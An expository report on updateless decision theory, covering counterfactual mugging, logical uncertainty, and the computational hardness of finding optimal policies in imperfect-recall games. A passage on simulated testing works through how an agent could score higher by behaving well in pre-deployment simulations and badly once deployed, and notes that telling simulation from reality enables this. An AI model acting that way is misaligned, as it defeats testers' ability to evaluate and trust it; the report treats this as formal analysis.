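# The computational cost of updateless decision theory and the ways proposed to reduce it

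## What an updateless agent has to work out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In the standard account, the agent starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before observing anything. As it makes observations, it updates by dropping the possibilities they rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by the updated probabilities.

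An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. It judges each policy by the prior alone. The agent uses its history, the sequence of observations it has received so far, only to look up which action the chosen policy assigns, and then takes that action. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the work on it since.

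For most decisions, the two procedures lead to the same action. Someone who decides in advance to take an umbrella if the forecast is rain does what they would have done by reading the forecast and then thinking. What they do on rainy days doesn't affect what happens on sunny ones, so the best policy is the best reaction to each forecast. The procedures can lead to different actions when behaviour in one situation affects what happens in another. LessWrong describes the problems suited to an updateless agent as those where the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any kind of sense input, including inputs it never gets.

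### Counterfactual mugging

The stock example comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega is an imaginary being, perfectly honest and very good at predicting what people will do. It tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 10 dollars on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the toss, together with the news that the coin fell tails, and the offer will never come again. (Nesov's own sums were 100 and 10,000 dollars, which changes nothing in the structure.)

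Judged from before the toss, the two policies compare like this:

- Pay on tails: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars
- Refuse on tails: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 dollars

An updateless agent therefore pays. An agent that updates first has already ruled out the heads branch when it decides, so it compares losing 10 dollars with losing nothing and refuses.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is often wrong. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, the paying policy is worth 50p − 5 dollars. The refusing policy is worth 50(1 − p) dollars, because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. With these stakes, paying is better whenever p is above 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

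The prior matters more, and it determines a good deal of what looks like the theory's verdict on a problem. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives money only to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega's gift is also 100 dollars, and the agent's prior gives probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − q) and refusing is worth 100q, so the agent should pay only if q is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Another commenter reached the same threshold with sums in the same ratio. Meeting Omega doesn't change the calculation, because an updateless agent keeps using the q it started with.

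These problems need an unusual kind of environment. In an ordinary problem, the chance of the next observation depends on the history and the agent's actions so far. In counterfactual mugging, it also depends on what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. After heads, whether the agent receives 100 dollars depends on what it would have done after tails. A policy-dependent environment therefore takes the whole policy as an input. For a policy π and a history h, the environment e(π, h) returns the probabilities of the next observation for an agent that follows π and has reached h. An updateless agent looks for the ex ante optimal policy, which is the π with the highest expected utility in e, as calculated before any observation arrives.

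Omega is unrealistic, but milder versions of this dependence are common. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only leaves Alice worse off. But if Bob can tell whether Alice would follow through, and seldom steals from people who would, then her willingness to retaliate helps determine whether he steals at all, and it may do her little harm because she rarely has to act on it.

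The case for building an agent this way rests mainly on stability. Before the toss, the refusing agent would have bound itself to pay if given the chance, so its earlier and later preferences conflict, a problem known on LessWrong as dynamic inconsistency. An AI system with such a conflict has an incentive to rewrite its own decision procedure, which is risky, so it seems better to start with a procedure that already acts as the agent would have committed itself to act. The main objection is that the agent knows the coin fell tails, so it will not receive the 100 dollars and paying only loses money. Nesov raised this objection in the original post and left open whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. Intuitions also depend on the framing. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people say yes to paying once Omega is part of the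 environment and regularly makes such offers. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over whether to judge the agent from before the toss or after it, which further calculation cannot settle.

### UDT1.0 and UDT1.1

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1.0, does not actually search through policies. It waits for an observation and then picks the single action with the best expected utility judged from the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the definition in full. Dai treats the world as one or more computer programs that run the agent's algorithm somewhere inside them. Let X be the input the algorithm receives, Y an output it might return, and E a complete record of how the programs run. The agent needs a function M(X, Y, E), which Dai called its mathematical intuition: the probability that events follow E if the algorithm returns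 Y on input X. With U(E) for the utility of that record, the agent returns the Y that maximises

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

UDT1.0 is updateless because its sum runs over every record, including those in which the input X never arises. In counterfactual mugging, X is the news of tails. If Y is "pay", M assigns half the weight to losing 10 dollars and half to gaining 100. The total is 45 again, so UDT1.0 pays.

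It pays because only one decision matters in that problem. Dai noticed that UDT1.0 can fail when two decisions have to be coordinated, and published an example and a fix in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, a forum post dated 19 February 2010. Omega copies the agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Without communicating, each copy chooses A or B. If their choices differ, each copy gets 10 dollars. If they match, both get nothing. The copies have the same preferences, and each values the other's 10 dollars as much as its own.

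Under UDT1.0, copy 1 knows its label and has to work out what answering A would be worth, which depends on what copy 2 does with the input "2". If copy 2 answers B with probability r, then A is worth 20r dollars and B is worth 20(1 − r). But copy 2 is running the same algorithm and faces the same question about copy 1. Nothing in the set-up favours one answer over the other, so r = ½ is a natural estimate, which makes A and B worth 10 dollars each. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

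UDT1.0 can succeed in this game if M is chosen to suit it. If M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 answers B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 answers A, both copies choose correctly and their beliefs come true. But M is supposed to be a general procedure for working out consequences, and someone who tunes it to this game has solved the game for the agent.

UDT1.1, the repaired version, chooses the best whole policy at the start and then follows it. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a complete input-output mapping f in place of a single input and output, and the agent looks for the f that maximises

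EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

The agent chooses a mapping from inputs to answers before looking at any input. The two copies have four mappings to consider. The two that give the same answer to both labels are worth 0, and the two that give different answers are worth 20 dollars. The best two mappings still tie, but the alphabetical rule now breaks ties between entire mappings, so both copies choose "1 gives A, 2 gives B". Each then gives the answer for its own label, and they collect the 20 dollars.

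UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 can also differ when there are no ties. In a variant described on LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. A simulation of the agent sees the coin land the other way and faces the same choice, and the agent gets nothing if the two choose differently. The best policy is to take the $20 however the coin lands. But if UDT1.0's prior gives more than a two-thirds chance that its counterpart takes the $10, then taking the $10 has the higher expected value, and the agent takes it. The counterpart reasons in the same way, and neither can do better by changing only its own action, so both stay with the smaller amount. UDT1.1 avoids this problem by directly comparing the policy of taking $10 on both outcomes with that of taking $20 on both. However, it has many more candidates to evaluate, since there are far more policies than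 actions.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

So far the agent has been uncertain about a coin toss, which an observation settles. In a variant, Omega looks up the millionth decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for 10 dollars. If it is odd, Omega pays 100 dollars to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying has an expected gain of 45 dollars, as with the coin. But in a sense the outcome was never a matter of chance, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, which the agent already knew.

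This kind of uncertainty, about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet worked out, is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of pi is. A reader has all the information that determines the answer but can hardly do better than guess. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. An agent that is certain of arithmetic but assigns equal probability to each possible digit violates this requirement, even though every real reasoner does the same.

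An updateless agent would need an account of logical uncertainty even if nobody offered it bets on pi. The chance r that copy 2 answers B is a probability about the output of the agent's own algorithm, whose code the agent has. According to LessWrong, the agent has to estimate what it would do in many kinds of situations while it is still deciding what to do in them.

The best-developed account is the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement proves true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Each day, a theorem prover adds a few proved statements, and a growing set of traders buys and sells shares. Each trader is a strategy that a computer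 can run reasonably fast. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If a fast strategy could find a pattern in which statements are true, it would make money until the prices reflected the pattern, often long before any proof appeared. If no fast strategy can predict better than chance whether distant digits of pi are even or odd, the prices for such statements settle near one half until the digits are computed. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the prices on any particular early day may be poor.

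An agent with probabilities of this sort can take Omega's bet on the digit, but whether it should stand by the bet afterwards is a harder question. The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent that will have the computing power to find the digit once Omega makes the offer, but has to settle its decision algorithm earlier, without that power. The argument uses the example of an AI that writes a program to face Omega in its place and keeps the winnings. All that matters about the program is whether it pays Omega, so the AI is in effect taking or declining a bet that wins 100 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 10 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits at all will take this bet, so it will write a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit is even. The post calls this conclusion startling and looks for a way to avoid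 it.

Some commenters doubted that the problem makes sense. With a coin, if it lands heads, Omega can simply run the agent's algorithm on the input "tails". If the digit is odd, Omega has to find out what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, but an agent that verifies correctly will never find that. One proposed remedy is to compare proof lengths. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega counts the agent as a payer. Dai asked why an agent should suffer if the digit itself happened to have a very short proof, since the agent's own conduct would then hardly affect the result. The remedy seems workable only while the digit is much harder to reason about than the agent is.

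### Choosing early and knowing little

This leaves open when the agent should choose. Under timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky devised, an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act given everything it has observed so far. According to LessWrong, such an agent refuses to pay Omega, whereas a UDT agent pays. Only an agent that chooses before the toss can weigh heads against tails. The same is true of computation. An agent that fixes its policy before working out the digit expects to gain 45 dollars from Omega's offer, but if it works out the digit first, it already knows whether the offer is a gift or a loss. The earlier an agent chooses, the more situations its choice covers and the more bargains of this kind it can make.

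But each step back also leaves the agent with less information to base its choice on. This problem doesn't show up in the coin case, because one half is the best probability anyone could have had before the toss, but it does in the digit case. If Omega makes its offer about many different digits, an agent that pays gains about 45 dollars per offer on average, since roughly half the digits are odd. If Omega keeps making the offer about the same digit, and that digit is even, the agent pays 10 dollars every time and never collects. The early estimate was reasonable when the agent made it, and a few seconds of computing would have corrected it, but the policy doesn't let the agent use the correction.

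Most of what an agent needs to know is more like the digit than the coin, including how well others around it can predict its behaviour, which commitments pay off, and which merely lock in a mistake. At the start, the agent has observed nothing that bears on these questions and has barely begun to think about them. UDT1.1 nevertheless requires it to decide then what it will do after every history it could encounter, and the number of policies it must compare grows double-exponentially with the length of those histories.

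## Searching every policy, and what it costs

### The tree of histories

Suppose an agent makes n decisions, each time choosing an action from a finite set A and then receiving an observation from a finite set O. Its possible histories form a tree whose root is the empty history and whose leaves are the complete histories of n observations. Each incomplete history has one branch for each possible next observation. A utility function U assigns each complete history a value between 0 and 1. We can let U depend only on observations without loss of generality, because an observation can record the action before it.

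A policy π assigns an action to every history with fewer than n observations. The policy-dependent environment e(π, h) then gives the probabilities of the next observation after h. Multiplying these probabilities along the path from the root to a leaf gives P(h | π), the probability that an agent following π ends up with the complete history h. UDT1.1 looks for the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h), summed over every complete history h.

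The direct method is to compute this sum for every policy and choose the policy with the largest. With two actions and two observations, the agent acts at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 histories. A policy picks one of two actions at each history, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) policies.

| Observations (n) | Decision points | Policies | Records to visit in an ordinary environment |
|---|---|---|---|
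| 3 | 7 | 128 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 341 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 | 349,525 |

A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would finish n = 5 in about two seconds. It would take 292 years to finish n = 6, which has 63 decision points. The number of policies is roughly |A| raised to the power |O|^n. This growth is double-exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with n.

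The last column of the table gives the work for an ordinary environment, where the next observation depends only on what the agent has seen and done so far. There the agent can use backward induction, starting with the final decision. For each possible record of past actions and observations, it calculates the average utility of each action, keeps the better one and notes its value. It then moves back one decision and repeats the process using those values. Each record has four continuations (two actions times two observations), so there are (4^n − 1)/3 records, and the agent visits each one once. At n = 10 that is about 350,000 visits, which takes a computer well under a second. The work still grows exponentially with n, but not doubly exponentially.

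Backward induction requires that an action's value depend only on what comes after it. In a policy-dependent environment, the value can also depend on branches the agent has already ruled out, so an agent that uses backward induction refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Environments that reward a single policy

In policy-dependent environments, it is hard to improve on searching every policy, because the payoff of one policy need not be related to the payoff of any other. Suppose Omega bases the payoff on what the agent would do in four situations, with two actions available in each. There are 16 possible policies, and Omega can assign any payoff to each, so the agent cannot infer the last payoff from the other 15.

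The same thing can happen across the whole tree. For any policy π*, there is an environment in which the first observation is 1 if the agent's policy is exactly π* and 0 otherwise, with utility 1 for every history that begins with 1 and 0 for the rest. An agent whose policy differs from π* at a single history, even one it would never reach, gets zero utility. If an algorithm learns about this environment by testing policies, each failed test rules out one policy but doesn't indicate which to try next. If π* could be any policy, the algorithm has to test about half of them on average, which is more than a billion at n = 5. No method of this kind can do much better than exhaustive search in every environment, so a faster one requires the assumption that environments like this don't arise.

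Even writing down the environment e is hard, because a full table needs an entry for every policy at every decision point. With two possible observations, each entry is a single number, the probability that the next observation is 1. The table has 896 entries at n = 3 and about 67 billion at n = 5. The table for an ordinary environment has 42 entries at n = 3 and 682 at n = 5.

UDT1.1 takes this table as given. The agent's prior must already include how the world would respond to each policy it might adopt, although the name "updateless" suggests an agent that manages without information about the world. Other agents collect this kind of information as they go along, but in UDT1.1 it is part of the problem statement, usually with no account of where it came from.

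Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from limited data, helps to explain why this matters. A Bayesian agent aims to do well on average according to its prior. Learning theorists often fix a set of environments instead and ask whether one strategy can eventually do well in all of them. If the set is too rich, no strategy can. For example, suppose a learner has to predict an unknown yes-or-no property of 20-digit binary strings. If the property could be anything, the answer for one string gives no information about the others, so the learner needs nearly all of the 1,048,576 answers. If the learner knows that the property is whether some particular digit is 1, the answers for five well-chosen strings are enough to find the digit.

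The set of all policy-dependent environments is so rich that no strategy can learn to behave well in every one of them. Choosing a prior doesn't avoid the difficulty. If an agent reliably learns about its environment, its prior must put most of its weight on a set of environments that is learnable, at least in a loose sense. So any prior over policy-dependent environments that has good guarantees probably restricts the environments, even if only implicitly. On this diagnosis, UDT has been hard to turn into an algorithm because it is usually stated for every environment at once.

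UDT1.1 relies on facts about what sort of environment it is in, and it gets them by assumption. An agent that learns the same facts may seem to have gone back to updating, but this objection seems convincing mainly when the contents of the prior are left vague.

Many policy-dependent environments have short descriptions. Counterfactual mugging fits in a paragraph, and other restrictions also shrink the table, such as assuming that the effects of separate decisions add up. An algorithm that can read the description can also do better than one that can only test policies. Given the rule "pay only those who follow π*", for example, it can just copy out π*. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that quickly finds the best policy from any short, complete description, but results from game theory make such an algorithm very unlikely.

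### Predictors and forgetful players

The results concern games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things it once knew. They apply to updateless agents because a predictor might simulate the agent. Suppose Omega predicts the agent by running its program on the input "tails". The program then runs on that input in the simulation and perhaps again in reality, and the agent can't tell the two runs apart. In game theory, a set of decision points that a player can't tell apart is an information set, and the player must use the same rule at all of them. The simulated and real runs belong to one information set, so to the agent the prediction is like a decision point that it may return to without remembering the first visit. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives simulation as one of several reasons to study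 forgetful AI agents. Others include privacy rules that require a system to delete data, and programs that run as many copies with no contact between them.

The main condition for this translation is that the agent must be unable to distinguish the simulation from reality. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in modelling the testing of AI agents in simulation. If something in the input reveals the simulation, the simulated and real runs are separate decision points, and the agent can behave well in one and badly in the other. Each run must also draw its own random numbers. If the simulation copies the real agent's random numbers, the two answers always match and the sums below change.

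The predictor must also run the program. One that instead reads the code and reasons about it could pay only those agents whose probability of paying is above 99 per cent, and no fixed number of trial runs can reproduce that sharp cut-off. The game-theoretic results therefore cover only some of the predictors that UDT has to deal with. This is enough to show that the problem is hard, since a method that handled every policy-dependent environment would have to handle these predictors too.

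The standard example of a forgetful player is the absentminded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two exits that look alike, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether there was another before it. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) uses a version in which leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The same numbers could describe a predictor that runs the agent's program once before the real choice. If the simulated agent exits, the predictor sends the real agent away with nothing. Otherwise, the real agent gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing.

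A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. But the driver can also choose at random. If x is the probability of continuing at an exit, the expected utility is

u(x) = (1 − x) × 0 + x(1 − x) × 4 + x² × 1 = 4x − 3x².

The slope, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3, where the utility is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. So the ex ante optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which beats both deterministic policies. The earlier policy counts therefore understate the size of the search, because they leave out policies that randomise.

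A driver who could remember would continue once, then exit, and get 4. A driver who forgets cannot make up the difference by calculating more, because no policy gets more than 4/3 on average without memory. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) call the gain from perfect memory the value of recall and find that in general it has no upper limit.

The driver's utility contains x² because one path can pass through the same information set twice. More generally, the probability of reaching any outcome is the product of the probabilities of each decision and any chance events along the way. The expected utility is the sum of these products weighted by the payoffs, so it is always a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega simulates the agent and the agent pays with probability x, the polynomial is ½ × 100x −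 ½ × 10x = 45x.

Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial over such probabilities into a game for one forgetful player. Chance picks one term of the polynomial, and the player then passes through an information set for each variable in that term. If the player's choices match the term, the payoff is the term's coefficient divided by the probability that chance picks that term. Finding the best policy in these games is therefore equivalent to maximising an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities.

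### How hard it is to find the best policy

Maximising polynomials is NP-hard. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

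In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player has a policy worth at least a given amount. One version of the proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

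The proof turns the formula into a game, which can be described using Omega. Omega picks a clause at random and runs the agent's program three times, once for each variable in the clause. Each run receives only the name of a variable and has to answer "true" or "false". Omega pays 1 if the three answers satisfy the clause and 0 if they don't. Because the input doesn't identify the clause, a deterministic policy gives the same answer about x₄ whichever clause x₄ came from. Such a policy therefore assigns one value to each variable, and its expected utility is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. The agent can get an expected utility of 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to find the best policy would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

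These games are small enough to write out in full. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses gives a tree of 3,001 nodes, but the agent has about 10^15 deterministic policies to choose from. So the search would still be difficult even if the agent had a complete and compact description of its environment.

Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't help much either. The 2023 paper shows that the problem has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless NP = ZPP, which most computer scientists think is false. Such a scheme would get as close to the best value as the user asks, in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision. ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average.

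That result holds even for games with a single information set. Suppose Omega has a map of which people in a group know each other. It runs the agent's program twice, asking for a name each time, and pays 1 if the two people named are different and know each other. The best policy is to find a largest set of people who all know one another and pick from it at random, which is worth 1 − 1/k if the set has k members. Finding the size of that set is NP-hard. The agent has only one decision point, so there is no tree of policies to search, and the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the probabilities.

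Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended these results in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. They note that the problem stays NP-hard even if the algorithm may be off by any fixed amount below 1/8 of the range of payoffs. The 3SAT game shows where the 1/8 comes from. If every clause has three different variables, an agent that answers by tossing a fair coin fails a clause only when all three answers are wrong, which has probability 1/8, so its expected utility is 7/8. It is NP-hard to tell whether the best the agent could get is 1 or only barely more than 7/8.

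The 2024 paper also shows that the games stay hard without an outside source of chance, because the player's own forgetful randomising can take its place. A single information set that each path visits at most twice is enough to make them hard. Deciding exactly whether a policy can reach a given value may be harder still. Hugo Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and is probably larger. One reason to think so is that the best probabilities can be irrational, so they can't always be written out in full as a proof for a computer to check.

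These games are much easier to solve when the player never forgets anything. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a single player with perfect recall can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, even if the player can't see everything that happens.

Ordinary planning can also be hard, depending on how the problem is described. People who design planning systems usually list the states the world can be in and how actions change them, which takes far less space than writing out the whole tree. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that, given such a description, planning over a limited number of steps with only partial information about the state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in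 the class. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger, but this doesn't make ordinary planning harder than the updateless problem, because the PSPACE result measures difficulty against the size of a short description and the NP results measure it against the size of the full tree. On the full tree, ordinary planning takes polynomial time and the updateless problem is NP-hard. On short descriptions, the updateless problem is at least as hard as ordinary planning, since it includes ordinary environments as a special case.

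Planners that update also face hard problems, and people build useful planners by approximating, so hardness alone is not a reason to give up on updateless agents. But an updateless agent loses the relatively fast method that works once the tree is available.

### Settling for an equilibrium

Since the best policy is hard to find, researchers have looked at weaker targets. One is a policy that the agent has no reason to depart from at any single moment, given that it follows the policy the rest of the time. The literature calls this a CDT equilibrium, and this report calls it a causal equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. When the agent considers a change at one visit to an information set, it assumes that its behaviour at every other visit stays fixed, even at visits it can't tell apart from this one.

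The simulation problems of Tewolde and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In one of them, a tester may simulate an agent up to twice before deploying it, and goes ahead with each simulation with probability 4/5. If the agent ever behaves badly in a simulation, it gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

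(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The first bracket is the probability of reaching deployment, and the second is the average payoff there. An agent that always behaves badly gets 2, since it reaches deployment only when the tester skips the simulations. If it instead behaves well once, in the first simulation, it still has to avoid a second simulation to get the 10. If it behaves well only in deployment, it gives up 9. Weighted by how often each case arises, the payoff from behaving well once is 1.8, which is less than 2, so always behaving badly is a causal equilibrium. But an agent that behaves well about 55 per cent of the time gets 2.43. Changing one visit at a time misses this gain, because it comes from passing both simulations.

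The 2023 paper shows that causal equilibria are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the utility polynomial. These are the policies where no small shift in the probabilities raises utility to first order, meaning that any gain is vanishingly small compared with the shift. The equivalence follows from the product rule. If a path visits an information set three times, the derivative of its probability is a sum of three terms, each of which changes the probability at one visit and holds the other two fixed, as an agent does when it considers a one-off departure. Every maximum is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point, but so are some policies that are far from the maximum.

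Finding such a point to high precision is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). CLS contains problems where a solution must exist because a process of small improvements in a continuous space has to stop somewhere, though it may take a very long time to stop. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in CLS, but they are probably easier than NP-hard problems. If finding a causal equilibrium were NP-hard, then NP would equal co-NP, so every "no" answer to an NP problem would also have a short proof. Few computer scientists expect that to be true.

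A stronger condition comes from evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what it does elsewhere. In an evidential equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing its behaviour at every visit to one information set at once while keeping the rest of its policy fixed. This is close to how UDT1.0 chooses, since every run of the program with the same input gives the same output. Always behaving badly in the simulation problem is not an evidential equilibrium, because the agent has only one information set and could move all of its behaviour to 55 per cent at once. An agent with several information sets can still get stuck with a worse policy. In the coin example, the agent that keeps taking $10 when it could have had $20 is in both kinds of equilibrium. Raising the larger prize can make this loss arbitrarily large, and Tewolde and colleagues make the same point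 with a similar game.

The 2024 paper shows that finding an evidential equilibrium is complete for PLS, or polynomial local search, at least when the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit. PLS is like CLS, except that the search moves step by step among a finite set of candidates. Each step is quick, but the number of steps can be enormous. PLS contains CLS and is probably larger, so causal equilibria seem to be easier to find. The table shows how difficulty depends on precision. The allowed error is exponentially small in the size of the game at high precision, and shrinks only polynomially at moderate precision.

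| Target | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evidential equilibrium, limited number of actions | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

NP-complete means both NP-hard and in NP. For the best policy, the entries refer to deciding whether the agent can reach a given value. Without the limit on actions, no polynomial-time algorithm finds evidential equilibria even at moderate precision, unless NP = ZPP. When the limit holds, an equilibrium is a realistic target for a builder, because moderate precision is usually good enough. Local optima of this kind are a common substitute for the best policy, but the equilibrium found may be a poor one.

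### Recent algorithms

Until recently, people analysed these games mostly by hand. Zheng and colleagues have now applied a general method for finding the true maximum of a polynomial. The idea is to prove that no policy does better than some value t by writing t − u(x) in a form that obviously can't be negative. For the absentminded driver,

4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no policy is worth more than 4/3. The policy x = 2/3 achieves this value because it makes the square zero. For larger games, a computer searches for a similar sum of squares, with added terms that express the limits on the probabilities. If it doesn't find one that matches the best value, it repeats the search with higher-degree polynomials. The bounds approach the true maximum as the degree rises. In games where no path visits an information set twice, the method is exact once the degree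 reaches a level determined by the number of information sets.

The method finds the best policy and proves that it is the best, but its running time rises steeply with the number of information sets. In tests on random polynomials of degree four with three actions at each information set, it took 0.02 seconds for two information sets, 21 seconds for seven, and about 44 minutes for nine. The observation tree has seven decision points when n = 3 and 15 when n = 4. The tests also included gradient ascent, which starts from a random policy and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises utility fastest. On average, between 71 and 88 per cent of the random starts reached the true maximum, depending on the size of the game. In some games only about 1 per cent did, and the result of gradient ascent does not show whether it has reached the maximum.

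Another approach is to simplify the game first. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives two ways to transform a game in which no path repeats an information set into one where the player forgets only its own past actions, a better-understood kind of forgetting. But according to Zheng and colleagues, the transformed game can be exponentially larger than the original.

For bigger games, the 2026 benchmark study by Tewolde and colleagues is the best guide to what is practical. Its 61 test problems are of three types: simulated testing, searching for suitable candidates while forgetting the unsuitable ones, and random games. Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the true maximum, finished only 28 per cent of them. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on the other types with more than about 20,000.

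Methods that look only for a causal equilibrium handled trees with millions of nodes. The best belonged to a family called regret matching, long used in designing poker programs. After each round, the algorithm calculates how much better each action would have done than the current policy. It adds up these regrets over time and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring actions whose total is negative. A variant called regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, it took seven minutes, compared with 45 for gradient ascent.

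The equilibria it found were often good. In every reported case where Gurobi established the true maximum, the faster methods also reached it. But those problems were all small, and the paper also includes a game in which the methods settle on a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

These results now have some theoretical support. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, prove that regret matching+ gets within ε of a causal equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, given a suitable starting point. With the usual starting point and more than one information set, the bound rises to 1/ε⁸. Plain regret matching can need exponentially many rounds, because it may take a very long time to retry an action with a large negative total.

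All of these methods start from a complete game tree, including every run that a predictor makes of the agent's program. This may be reasonable when a tester runs a few known simulations, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know who is predicting it, or how. Even with a complete tree, the best policy is hard to find when payoffs depend on combinations of answers, as they do in the 3SAT game, where the utility contains products of three probabilities. The utility in counterfactual mugging is 45x, which has no such products. If every environment were like that, the agent could choose its action at each decision point separately.

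## Assuming that the effects of separate decisions add up

Counterfactual mugging is easy to solve because the agent's answer on tails has a fixed effect on what happens after heads. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p and the agent pays with probability x, the chance of receiving the 100 dollars after heads is

px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x.

Each percentage point added to x changes this chance by the same amount. A function is called affine if it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. One way to shrink an updateless agent's problem is to assume that the whole environment is affine.

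### The definition and the saving

In a locally affine environment, a change in the agent's behaviour at one decision point shifts the probability of each observation by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. In symbols, let π(a | h′) be the probability that policy π takes action a after history h′. For every history h and observation o, there are fixed numbers c and w such that

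e(π, h)(o) = c(h, o) + Σ w(h, o, h′, a) × π(a | h′), summed over every decision point h′ and action a.

A strongly locally affine environment must also return probabilities between 0 and 1, whatever policy the agent follows. In an environment that is only locally affine, the numbers for the different observations must add up to 1, but some policies may produce numbers below 0 or above 1. Such invalid probabilities arise when one approximates other environments.

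Ordinary environments are strongly locally affine as long as each observation records the action before it, because what follows h then depends only on the action at h. The game with two copies of the agent is different, because the effect of copy 1's answer depends on how copy 2 answers. If copy 1 answers A with probability x and copy 2 with probability y, their answers differ with probability x + y − 2xy, so raising x helps if y is below one half and hurts if y is above it.

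The assumption greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to describe an environment. The full table for a policy-dependent environment has about |A|^(|O|^n) × |O|^(n+1) numbers. A locally affine environment needs only one number for each combination of an action, an observation and two histories (one where the agent acts and one where the effect shows up). There are about |O|^n histories of each kind, so the total is about |A| × |O|^(2n+1).

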